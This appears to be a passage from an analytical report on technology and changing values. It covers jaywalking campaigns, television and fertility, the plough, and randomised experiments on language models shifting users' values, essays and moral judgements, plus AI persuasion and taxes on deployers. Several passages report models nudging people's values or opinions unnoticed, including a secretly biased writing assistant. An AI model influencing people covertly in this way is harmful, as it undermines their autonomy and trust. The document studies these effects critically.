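Cars, television and the plough each spread while people's values were changing, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the change. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) calls this a "chicken-and-egg question" for television, because programmes may change what viewers value or reflect an earlier change. Historians can look for people who set out to change a value and follow the dispute through the documents they left, while economists can compare places that a technology reached with similar places that it didn't reach.

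### How crossing the road became the walker's fault

In 1910 most Americans thought a city street was open to anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct other people, including children at play. A motorist who drove faster than a horse was to blame for any harm he did. By 1930 most people agreed that streets were mainly for cars and that a pedestrian who got in the way was a "jaywalker". *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) traces the change through the history of that word. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city.

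Norton's sources include newspaper reports, readers' letters, motor-trade journals, court rulings, the proceedings of the National Safety Council and dictionaries. The letters record the opinions of pedestrians, who had no trade journal. In the motor-trade journals, industry leaders told one another what they were trying to do. Norton also searched five large newspapers for the word and its variants. He found 119 articles from all the years up to 1922, and 124 uses in 1924.

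In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that shut off its engine at 25 miles an hour. Voters rejected the law after car interests ran an expensive campaign against it. Norton argues that the threat of this law, more than anything else, convinced the car industry that it had to change what people thought streets were for.

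The Chicago Motor Club bought newspaper space to claim that reckless pedestrians caused almost 90% of collisions between cars and people. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, sent newspapers blank accident forms, drew its own conclusions from the completed forms and sent the papers its statistics. Its spokesman George Graham announced that pedestrians were usually at fault before the first forms came back. During city "safety weeks", Boy Scouts handed cards to people who cut corners when crossing the street, telling them they were jaywalking. At a parade in New York, a clown let a slow Model T bump into him repeatedly while the crowd laughed.

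Pedestrians, parents, most judges and some officials resisted the campaign against jaywalking. Women in Kansas City hit policemen with parasols for trying to keep them out of the road. One Michigan couple collected about 15 warning cards by deliberately crossing in the wrong place. Bruce Cobb, a traffic-court magistrate in New York, suspected that the blame placed on jaywalkers was a "smoke screen" for the industry's own failings. Opponents also tried to popularise the insult "jay driver", but they had no backer as powerful as the car industry, and "jay" meant a bumpkin, which did not seem to describe a man in control of a car.

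The best evidence that the campaigns mattered comes from Los Angeles. Pedestrians there had ignored police rules, painted crossings and signs against jaywalking. In November 1924 the city council approved a stricter traffic code sponsored by a commission that car interests dominated. The code took effect in January 1925. This time the local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations explained the rules every night. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, to make bystanders stare and laugh. Within about a year, a reporter found that pedestrians obeyed the signals.

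But publicity was not the only difference, because the police had also begun to make more arrests by then. Cars themselves were also frightening people off the road. Probably well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those killed in cities were on foot. Norton has no example of a city that had cars but no campaigns. His documents show convincingly who wanted the change and how they pursued it, but not how much of it they caused. Automobile and American Life (2009), in a review of his later book *Fighting Traffic*, goes further and concludes that interest groups decided how Americans would use the car.

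Norton notes that many people went on crossing the street wherever they thought it safe. Public opinion about who was at fault changed more than their behaviour did, and that opinion affects which costs people notice. People can also stop discussing a cost publicly even though it hasn't become smaller. In the early 1920s, bereaved parents dedicated public monuments to children killed in the streets. Legal History Blog (2012) quotes Norton as saying that people now treat such a death as the family's private loss.

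### Substitutes for a coin toss

To find out whether television changes values, researchers would ideally choose at random which villages get it. With enough villages, the two groups would start out alike on average in wealth, religion and everything else, so any large difference that appeared later would be due to television. Researchers can rarely run such an experiment on a whole country, so economists look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to people's values determined who got the technology.

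One kind of study compares places that received television at different times. Suppose a network reaches some towns in 1975 and others in 1985. Over those ten years, yearly births per 100 women fall from 12 to 9 in the early towns and from 11 to 10 in the later towns. The fall in the later towns suggests that births would have fallen by 1 anyway, so television accounts for 2 of the early towns' fall of 3. This assumes that births in both groups would have fallen equally without television, which may be false if the network went first to the towns that were modernising fastest. Researchers therefore check whether birth rates in the two groups were already diverging before the signal arrived.

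Terrain can work much like the coin. Two villages may be equally far from a transmitter, but one has a mountain in the way, and the villagers' beliefs didn't determine where the mountain is. The comparison is misleading if the mountain affects village life in other ways, for example by making it harder to get to market.

### Soap operas in Brazil and cable television in India

Brazil's soap operas, or *novelas*, showed families much smaller than real ones, and a single network, Globo, made nearly all of them. Globo's signal reached different areas at different times. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used this variation and census data for 1970–1991, and found significantly lower fertility among women in areas that had the signal. The effect was strongest for poorer women and for those in the middle and later part of their childbearing years, which suggests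 that couples stopped having children at a younger age.

Babies' names suggest that the programmes themselves had an influence, since new roads or factories could explain smaller families but could hardly explain the choice of names. Urban Demographics' *Media Exposure and Reproductive Behavior* (2013) quotes a comparison from an earlier version of the research. The twenty most popular names for newborns had about a 33% chance of including the name of a main character from that year's *novelas* in areas with the signal, and an 8.5% chance in areas without it.

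The main doubt is whether Globo expanded first into places where families were already shrinking. La Ferrara and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it did not seem to drive their result. A second difficulty is that births are a behaviour, which can change without a change in values. A woman may always have wanted two children and learned from television that other people managed to have only two.

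Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, studied attitudes more directly, using a survey that followed the same people in rural India for three years while cable television was reaching some of their villages. According to NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), people in villages that got cable named fewer situations in which it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Women's autonomy and girls' school enrolment rose, and births fell, mainly because women waited longer between children. Some of these effects were as large as the difference Jensen and Oster found between people about five years apart in schooling.

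Such large changes within three years are suspicious. Cable companies may have picked villages that were already changing, although Jensen and Oster argue that earlier trends do not explain their results. Viewers may also have learned which answers sound modern without changing their minds. This second objection applies less to the results on births and schooling.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All you need is cable TV?*, reanalysed the survey with the original data and code. Most of the results held, but they found no effect on uneducated women. When they used theory to decide which answers to combine into each measure, the effect on tolerance of violence shrank and the effect on autonomy weakened. They also doubted that the study had enough statistical power to detect a real effect reliably. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

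### One more channel in Java

The political scientist Robert Putnam suggested that television had helped reduce participation in America's clubs and community groups. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) tested this idea in more than 600 villages in Java, where mountains block some signals. He compared villages in the same district and controlled for elevation, distance from towns and many other characteristics.

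| | Average | Change with one more television channel |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on television and radio | 180 minutes a day | +14 minutes |
| Social groups in a village | 179 | −7% |
| Types of group a person took part in over three months | 4.3 | −0.19 |
| People who say that people in general can be trusted | 25% | −3.6 percentage points |

The number of groups that ran a shared savings scheme fell by about 14% for each extra television channel. People did not seem to replace the groups' meetings with informal visits, which may also have become rarer. Visits to and from households without a television fell most, though this result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. If this effect is real, it is an external cost in the strict sense, because a family that never bought a television sees less of neighbours who stay at home to watch theirs.

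Olken also used staggered arrival, in this case of television channels in Indonesia. Outside the capital, the country had a single state channel until private stations began to spread in 1993. Olken compared areas that gained many channels with areas in the same district that gained few. Each extra channel lowered the chance that a person took part in any group by 2.4 percentage points. It reduced the number of types of group in a village by only 0.014, so five extra channels would account for a loss of 0.07. Across the country, the average village had 3.2 of the four types recorded in national surveys in 2003, up from 2.8 in 1990, so comparing those two years alone would suggest the opposite effect, that television brought people together.

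Olken cannot separate the effects of television from those of radio, because villages with good reception of one tend to have good reception of the other. His Java results also depend on how reception is measured. In the Java survey, he asked households which channels they could receive clearly enough to watch. When he replaced their answers with village heads' reports from a government survey, he found no significant effect of reception on viewing time or the number of groups. He suggests that the government's question was less precise. This is plausible, but his national results rely on the same reports, so the Java survey is the stronger evidence.

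It is also unclear how much of this was a change in values. People who watch more television have less time for meetings, even if they value their neighbours as much as ever. The fall in trust is harder to explain by a lack of time, and Olken takes it as a sign that attitudes changed too.

### The plough and women's work

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Around 2000, the share who agreed ranged from 3.6% in Iceland to 99.6% in Egypt. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) trace part of such differences to pre-industrial farming methods.

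They test an idea that the economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970. Farming with a hoe is slow work that both sexes can do, and a mother can easily break off to look after a child. A plough requires upper-body strength, and the animals that pull it are dangerous to small children nearby. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did. In societies with ploughs, men therefore tended to work in the fields and women in the home, and people came to see this arrangement as natural.

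Alesina and colleagues combined anthropologists' records of 1,265 ethnic groups with modern surveys, using languages to work out where each group's descendants live. On a scale from 1, where only men farmed, to 5, where only women did, groups that used the plough scored 0.88 points lower than otherwise similar groups, a large gap given the average score of 3. The descendants of plough users today have less equal beliefs about women's work, and fewer of the women have jobs, own firms or hold political office. The pattern also appears within countries and within their districts.

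The main doubt is whether the plough changed beliefs or societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt it. Alesina and colleagues use terrain and climate to separate the two. Wheat, barley and rye benefit greatly from ploughing, while sorghum and millet benefit much less. Societies on good wheat land were therefore more likely to adopt the plough, whatever they believed about women. Estimates based only on this difference in land agree with the simpler comparisons.

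But land can shape a society in other ways. For example, plough societies also tended to have more complex governments. Alesina and colleagues control for this and many other characteristics, but they cannot rule out every alternative. A common objection is that Europe and the United States have long used the plough and yet treat women relatively equally. Alesina and colleagues reply that these countries are above average but not among the most equal. In 2000, the United States ranked 47th of 181 countries for women's participation in the labour force.

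Old beliefs could survive because people keep passing them on, or because laws and employers still reflect them. To separate these explanations, Alesina and colleagues studied immigrants' children who grew up with the laws and job markets of the United States or Europe. Those whose ancestors used the plough still held less equal beliefs about men and women, and the women among them were less likely to work. Alesina and colleagues describe such beliefs as rules of thumb that save people from judging each case afresh, and people may keep using them long after the original reason has gone.

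### Content, persistence and harm

Television seems to have changed values in different ways in different places. In India it seems to have made people less tolerant of violence against women, while in Java it seems to have made them less trusting. These results do not contradict each other, because the researchers measured different things, but they make a general verdict on television unhelpful. The Brazilian names are the clearest sign that content mattered. Content may matter less for effects that work through people's time, since watching any programme in the evening leaves less time for village meetings. Agents could have both kinds of effect, through what they write and through the human contact they replace.

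Only the plough study shows an effect that lasted for many generations. The Indian survey covered three years, and the Brazilian and Indonesian data covered little more than two decades at most. Farmers used ploughs for centuries, so there is little reason to expect a few years of using agents to have an equally lasting effect. But laws and infrastructure can help a new value last. After cities fined jaywalkers and rebuilt their streets for cars, people who wanted the old streets back had to change the laws and the streets as well as public opinion.

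It is also hard to agree which of these changes were harmful. Putnam's work implies that villages with fewer active groups should be worse governed, so Olken examined a road project in each village he studied. Attendance at project meetings fell by about 3% for each extra channel, but just as many people spoke. Engineers found no more money missing from the projects in villages with more channels, and by some measures they found less. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) describes this as a decline in the quantity of civic participation but not in its quality. Someone who values meetings for the company, or who depended on a savings group, would still consider the decline a loss.

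If we judge by the Indian villages' earlier values, growing disapproval of wife-beating was a change for the worse, but few readers will accept that conclusion. Smaller families in Brazil are good for a woman who wanted two children, but not for grandparents who hoped for ten grandchildren. Boserup's theory covers only where women worked when farms used the plough, not whether the plough left them better or worse off.

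### Where agents differ

A television station sends the same programme to everyone in range, whereas an agent adapts its replies to each user, so it may make one person more patient with strangers and another less. If the two effects were equally common, the average would not change, and a comparison of whole towns would miss them. Researchers would need to follow individuals and record what their agents did. Agents are more like the plough in that they also change who does which work, and they could alter beliefs about work without expressing any opinion.

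Agents can also spread faster than these technologies did. The comparisons in Brazil and India depended on some places not having a signal yet, but a company can offer a new agent to most of the world on the same day, regardless of terrain. Some delays will remain, such as when an employer gives agents to one office a year before another. But people in the second office will still receive messages from agents elsewhere. If those messages change their expectations, comparing the offices will understate the agents' effect.

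Deployers and AI companies may also try to influence the outcome, as the car industry did. Today, a plumber who ignores enquiries from agents is protecting his working day. If enough businesses call him backward, customers may blame him for the delay, and people will no longer think that anyone should compensate him for the time he loses to agents.

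## Experiments on whether language models change people's values and opinions

Researchers can choose at random which volunteers talk to a language model, which they could not do with villages getting television. Random assignment lets them test directly whether the conversations change people's values or opinions, at least over minutes or weeks.

### A thinking partner that gives no advice

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a conversation with a language model can shift people's value priorities when the model has no instruction to persuade them. Value priorities are the relative weight a person gives to different values at a given moment. In the study, 200 American adults read three dilemmas from real people, and after each one they wrote advice and answered a values questionnaire. All three dilemmas set personal interests against ties to other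 people. In one, the writer was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner liked the city they lived in.

Only the second round involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before they wrote their advice. The models were told to act as a "thinking partner", helping the participant to reason without recommending an action or promoting any value. A control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

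The questionnaire, a standard one by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, describes people and asks participants to rate how similar they are to each, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and his colleagues used a different third of it in each round, so nobody saw the same description twice. Seven descriptions per round were about personal interests, such as success and independence, and ten were about other people and social order, such as helping others and keeping traditions. A participant's personal-focus score is the average rating of the seven minus the average rating of the ten.

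At the start, every group's average score was between −0.29 and −0.47, so people slightly favored social values. Scores in all three model groups rose after the conversation. The table shows how much more they rose than the control group's.

| | Shift in points | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The last column divides the shift by 0.837 points, the standard deviation of the scores before anyone used AI, to compare it with the ordinary differences between people. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.51 would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 69% of it, and a *d* of 0.37 to above about 64%. A participant who rated three of the seven personal descriptions one point higher would match the ChatGPT group's shift.

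Most of the shift came from higher ratings for success and power. Concern for others was rated almost as highly as before, but it fell relative to the other values, mainly because their ratings rose.

One task later, with a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08. People had not become detectably more alike in which values they ranked highest, because they had all moved in the same direction from different starting points. Their advice borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations, but it did not become more similar from one person to the next. In the last round, however, people who had talked to a model differed less from one another than people in the control group did in how strongly they ranked some values above others, partly because the control group had become more varied.

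The experiment cannot show that talking to a machine caused the shift, because the conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the text and the models could raise points that the text left out. Extra reflection or new arguments may have been enough, and a ten-minute conversation with a friend might have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models pass on the individualism of the Western societies that produced them. That would explain why models from three companies had such similar effects, but the effects could also be similar if longer discussions tend to make people think about personal interests.

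### What a temporary shift can add up to

Whether such shifts accumulate depends on how much of each one survives until the next conversation. If a conversation adds a shift of *s* and a share *r* of the total survives, regular use brings the shift just after a conversation towards:

*s*/(1 − *r*)

If none of the shift from one conversation lasts until the next, the total shift never exceeds *s*, however often people use the model. If a third lasts, the total levels off at 1.5 times *s*. It would reach ten times *s* only if 90% lasted. The experiment suggests that *r*, the fraction that lasts, is near zero, but each final difference has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so *r* could still be a third. The formula also assumes that the tenth conversation has as much effect as the first, which nobody has tested.

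Even if shifts in people's values and opinions fade, the decisions they make in the meantime can add up. Someone who takes a job in another city will not move back when her questionnaire score returns to its earlier level. Suppose 1,000 people discuss such an offer with a model and 50 more of them accept than would have otherwise. Those 50 households have moved permanently, and some of the burden falls on their partners, friends and old neighbours. If models pushed people in random directions, the extra acceptances and refusals would roughly cancel out, but pushing them in the same direction has a net effect. Living in the new city might then change what people value, as Bowles's work on institutions would suggest.

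So far this is only a possibility. Rahman and colleagues did not score whether the advice favoured personal or social interests, so their study does not show that the shift changed anyone's recommendation or any decision with real consequences.

### Essays on money and happiness

A model can also change what people write without changing what they think. This still affects readers, who have only the text to judge by. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by 2026.

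Of those 55, 28 used the model lightly or not at all, and the rest, the heavy users, let it write much of their essay. Another model classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 40 in 100 essays were neutral without AI, about 68 would be neutral with heavy use. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. Light users' essays resembled those of the group without AI.

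The experiment randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Randomisation therefore doesn't rule out existing differences between heavy users and the control group. A fair test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't. If light users' essays were neutral 40% of the time and heavy users' 68%, the average for everyone with access would be about 54%. With so few people, a difference between 54% and 40% could easily be due to chance.

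The second part of the study avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had written essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three newer models and compared their revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. When asked for minimal edits, the models still removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns, which writers often use to describe their personal experience.

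Some revisions also changed the argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. After a grammar edit, the essay said that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". Abdulhai and colleagues report a general drift towards support for the cars, but they illustrate it mostly with examples, and their evidence for changes in wording is stronger. The test did not involve the writers, who might have rejected such edits. However, the heavy users were satisfied with essays that did not sound like them, which suggests that many writers would have accepted the edits.

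### Machine-written reviews at a scientific conference

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked for such effects in work that matters to other people, by studying peer reviews for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, classified 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as machine-written. To compare human and machine reviews of the same papers, the researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one of each.

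The machine-written reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, although the study's abstract gives the difference as a full point. The reviews differed more in what they discussed. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to mention its relevance. Models were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results and 84% more likely to comment on whether the method would work at a larger scale.

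Reviewers choose whether to use a model, as the essay writers did. Those who delegate may be busier or less expert than those who don't, and might have written different reviews even without a model. The detector also makes some mistakes. But even if delegation caused the whole change in criteria, the change isn't obviously bad, since science benefits from results that others can reproduce.

Even so, reviewers who use AI to save time together affect how papers are written. If a fifth of reviews give less weight to clarity and more to other qualities, authors, including those who never use AI, will learn to write for those qualities, even though nobody decided on the change.

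### Moral judgements two weeks later

In the thinking-partner study, the models had instructions not to take sides. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to change someone's mind. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

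After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four scenarios, it tried to change their judgement, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each scenario again straight after the chat, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

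| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| None (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The shifts lasted for two weeks, but the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where their ratings might have drifted anyway through regression to the mean. Someone who rates a scenario 8 on a bad day may well rate it 7 later, and a rating of 2 is likely to rise. The neutral chats don't rule out this drift, because their row averages high and low ratings together, so the downward and upward changes would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses excluded this explanation. A more convincing test would have the chatbot push some people away from the middle.

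Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an argument and still like the person making it. Participants did not consistently change how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

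These results may differ from those of the thinking-partner study, where the shift had gone by the next task, because the two studies measured different things. Teng's participants judged the same eight scenarios each time, so they only had to remember an argument about a particular teacher to keep their changed opinion. Rahman's participants answered general questions about themselves after moving on to a new dilemma. A changed opinion on one case may last for weeks, while the broader priorities behind it return to what they were within minutes. If so, lasting changes to people's values are less of a concern than lasting changes to their opinions on particular cases.

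Lasting influence can also be welcome. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment in which short conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

### Persuasion by champions and machines

The largest experiments concern political opinions, which are easier to change than values. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first two studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with a person or a model that argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success.

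| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 to 14 points |
| AI model at human speed and message length | about 10 points |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this narrowed its lead only slightly. Debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half, while the AI wrote nearly 300 almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Its advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply rather than from special skill at arguing.

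That advantage costs little. A typical conversation had six exchanges, so the AI wrote about 1,800 words, which would cost a few cents at the GPT-6 Sol prices given earlier. A debater's basic pay for 14 minutes, the median length of a conversation, was £7. In a final study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people by text to give real money to Save the Children.

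The effect on elections is harder to judge. Participants had agreed to a conversation and heard only one side, whereas a voter can ignore the message. If two campaigns both use persuasive agents, their effects may largely cancel out and leave both with the expense, as with the two shops whose agents rewrote their listings. If only one campaign can afford the best model, it could win for that reason alone.

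Persuasion is harmful when it misleads people or takes up their time without informing them, but a voter who learns a relevant fact and changes her opinion has gained something.

Safeguards that rely on people's own alertness may not help much. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people wrote with an assistant secretly biased towards one side of a debate. Afterwards, their attitudes leaned the same way, most had not noticed, and warnings made no difference.

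### A simulation of assistants that remember old values

The experiments ask whether models move people's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* considers the opposite danger, that personal assistants will hold values still when they ought to move. Its simulation gives each user an assistant that learns what the user values and reflects it back. Let *V* be the user's values, *M* the assistant's record of them and *E* the values that best suit current conditions. At each step:

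- the record changes by *λ*(*V* − *M*)
- the user's values change by *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) + *u*(*A* − *V*), plus a small random amount

The *α* term represents the assistant drawing users back towards their recorded past. The *w* term represents what users learn from experience, and the *u* term represents the pull of their neighbours, whose average values are *A*. The assistant updates its record at speed *λ*.

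Suppose *E* moves steadily in one direction. A user will follow at a distance, and for a single user the delay in steps is:

(1 + *α*/*λ*)/*w*

With the simulation's standard settings, where *w* is 0.05 and *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's influence, the delay would be 20 steps. An assistant with five times the influence would raise it to 120, while one that updated its record five times as fast would cut it to 24. Strong influence also slows recovery after a sudden change in conditions. Users in the model keep using the assistant because they judge it by how well it matches their own values, which are also out of date.

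The delay can spread to institutions. In one extension, *E* moves partly towards what people currently value, the way laws follow public opinion. If *E* follows opinion at the same rate as users learn from experience, the formulas imply that *E* moves at half its outside speed without the assistants' pull and at a third of its outside speed with it. The paper calls this "double stagnation".

These results depend heavily on what the assistants can do. In the model they only repeat the past, so the best amount of influence is none. A real assistant might tell its user that conditions had changed, which would increase *w* and shorten the delay. The basic model also leaves out the effect that Rahman and colleagues found, because an assistant that pulls each user towards her own past cannot push everyone in a new direction. None of the experiments measures *α*, so nobody knows whether the delay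 would be noticeable.

The model also defines movement towards *E* as an improvement. If conditions began to reward cruelty towards a minority, *E* would shift towards cruelty, and the simulation would count people's reluctance to follow as a loss. The same delay of 40 steps could be a harmful failure to adapt or a valuable defence of human rights. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* acknowledges that its model does not distinguish helpful from harmful change.

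### A study of agents over several years

All of these experiments tested conversations or help with writing. None involved an agent that sent enquiries, negotiated or took over an errand that used to bring two neighbours together. The experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks and mostly measured the model's users, not the people those users deal with, such as a plumber whose customers have become impatient.

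To find effects on people other than the user, researchers would have to randomise whole towns. In half of the towns, they could pay for capable agents for 60% of households, chosen by lottery, and in the rest they would pay for none. They would learn the most from people who lost the lottery. If those people's values changed more than the values of people in the other towns, their neighbours' agents would probably be the cause, since the researchers hadn't given them agents.

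Before handing out agents, the researchers would give everyone a values questionnaire and record behaviour such as how often people help a neighbour or how long they wait before complaining about a slow reply. They would repeat both every six months for five years. They would compare people by whether they were offered an agent, not by how much they used it, which avoids the weakness in the essay experiment. With participants' consent, they would also log what the agents did. In some towns, the agents could suggest asking a neighbour first, to test whether any loss of contact comes from agents in general or from how companies design them. After three years, the researchers could stop paying for the agents in half of the towns that have them and see whether people's values returned to their earlier level.

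To learn whether people consider a change a loss, each survey could describe life in the town before and after the agents arrived and ask residents to rate both. Researchers could then compare the ratings of residents whose values had changed with those of the rest.

Such a study would be large. If the average scores of different towns vary by 0.15 standard deviations, researchers would need about 43 towns in each half, with 200 people without agents in each town, to detect a shift of 0.1 among those people. That is 17,200 people in all. A shift of 0.1 is a fifth of what the ChatGPT group showed after ten minutes, but it could matter if it lasted and affected a whole country.

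The other towns would not stay free of agents for five years, so the study could only compare towns with many agents to towns with fewer. The agents would also change as companies replaced their models. A cheaper first step would be to add the values questionnaire, and questions about which agents people use, to household surveys that already follow the same people for years. Without random assignment, the surveys would give weaker evidence that agents caused any change in values, but they would record people's values before agents become common.

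## Ways to make deployers bear the costs

Charges and limits can give deployers a reason to send fewer messages, as when a plumber charges for each quotation. A survey can record that people have become less patient, but it doesn't give deployers that reason. The main instruments differ in who pays and what someone has to measure.

| Instrument | What it charges or limits | Who pays | What somebody must measure | External cost it fits |
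|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Text that a model reads and writes | Users, through the AI company | Tokens sold | Harm that grows with all AI use |
| Compute tax | Computing time or equipment | Whoever rents or owns it | Hours or machines | Harm from training and running models |
| Electricity tax | Power that data centres use | Data centre operators | Metered electricity | Pollution and strain on the grid |
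| Tradable permits | A total, such as all emissions | Companies that need extra permits | Each company's share of the total | Harm that depends on the total |
| Fee per submission | Each claim, report or enquiry | Sender | Number and length | Readers' time |
| Refundable deposit | Worthless submissions | Senders of worthless ones | Number and quality | Time lost on worthless submissions |
| Identity check with a rate limit | Submissions per person | Nobody, but heavy users must wait | Who is making each request | Surges from a few senders |
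| Liability | Damage after it happens | Deployer | Cause and size of the loss | Accidents with a known victim |

### One tax on harmful and harmless uses

The simplest tax charges every run the same amount. Suppose there are two groups of possible uses. In each group, 100 uses would bring a benefit between $0 and $1, another 100 between $1 and $2, and so on. Uses in the first group, such as sorting the owner's photographs, are harmless, while each use in the second costs other people $2. Without a tax, deployers make 200 harmful runs that are worth less than their full cost, with an average net loss of $1 each.

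A $1 tax on every run stops half of those 200 runs, and the other half still go ahead, at an average loss of 50 cents each. But the tax also stops 100 harmless runs that would have gained deployers an average of 50 cents each.

| Tax | Loss from harmful uses | Loss from harmless uses | Total welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| $1 on both groups | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| $2 on both groups | $0 | $200 | $200 |
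| $2 on the harmful group only | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A $2 tax on everything is no better than no tax, although $2 is exactly the damage that a harmful run does.

A flat tax achieves even less when harmful uses are rare. If 20 of the 200 uses per dollar are harmful, the loss without a tax is $40. The best flat tax is then 20 cents, the average external cost of all uses, and it reduces the loss to $36. In this simple case, the best flat tax removes a tenth of the loss when a tenth of the uses are harmful, compared with half when half are harmful.

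### Taxes on tokens, computing and electricity

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses a 10% token tax as an example. If an agent used ten cents' worth of tokens, the tax would be one cent, whether the agent sorted photographs or wrote to thirty plumbers. To cover the $270 of plumbers' time, the tax would have to be 2,700 times the price of the tokens, and nobody would use an agent to sort photographs at that rate.

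Tokens are a better guide to harms that come from the computing itself, such as pollution from power stations. Faivre and Cen compare three possible taxes on these harms. A tax on tokens doesn't cover the training of new models, and companies could avoid it by running their own models. A tax on rented computing covers training too, but large companies could avoid it by building data centres. A tax on electricity covers everything inside a data centre, but the operator pays it, so it affects developers and deployers only if the operator raises its prices.

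Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would apply a token tax only to consumers' own use. They would keep compute taxes mainly for a later stage, when autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and absorb much of it themselves. They reason that taxing what businesses use in production makes production less efficient. However, their aim is to raise revenue as wages shrink, and they leave aside taxes meant to correct harm. Exempting businesses from a tax of that kind would be a mistake, because a message from a company's agent takes as long to read as one from a consumer's agent.

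By December 2026, at least two American states had charges on data centres in force that apply to AI computing. Neither charge depends on what an agent does. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028, whether or not their computers run AI. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, calls it the first tax of its kind. Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data centre equipment.

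The tax is too small to affect how people use agents. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites estimates that an ordinary chatbot query uses about 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours. An agent run that used a hundred times as much energy would add less than 0.04 cents to the operator's tax.

Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year from the charge and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Once the industry uses about 55 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, its total net payment stops rising, although a single operator still pays more if its share grows. The money Virginia keeps goes into the state's general budget, so people who live near data centres have no special claim to it.

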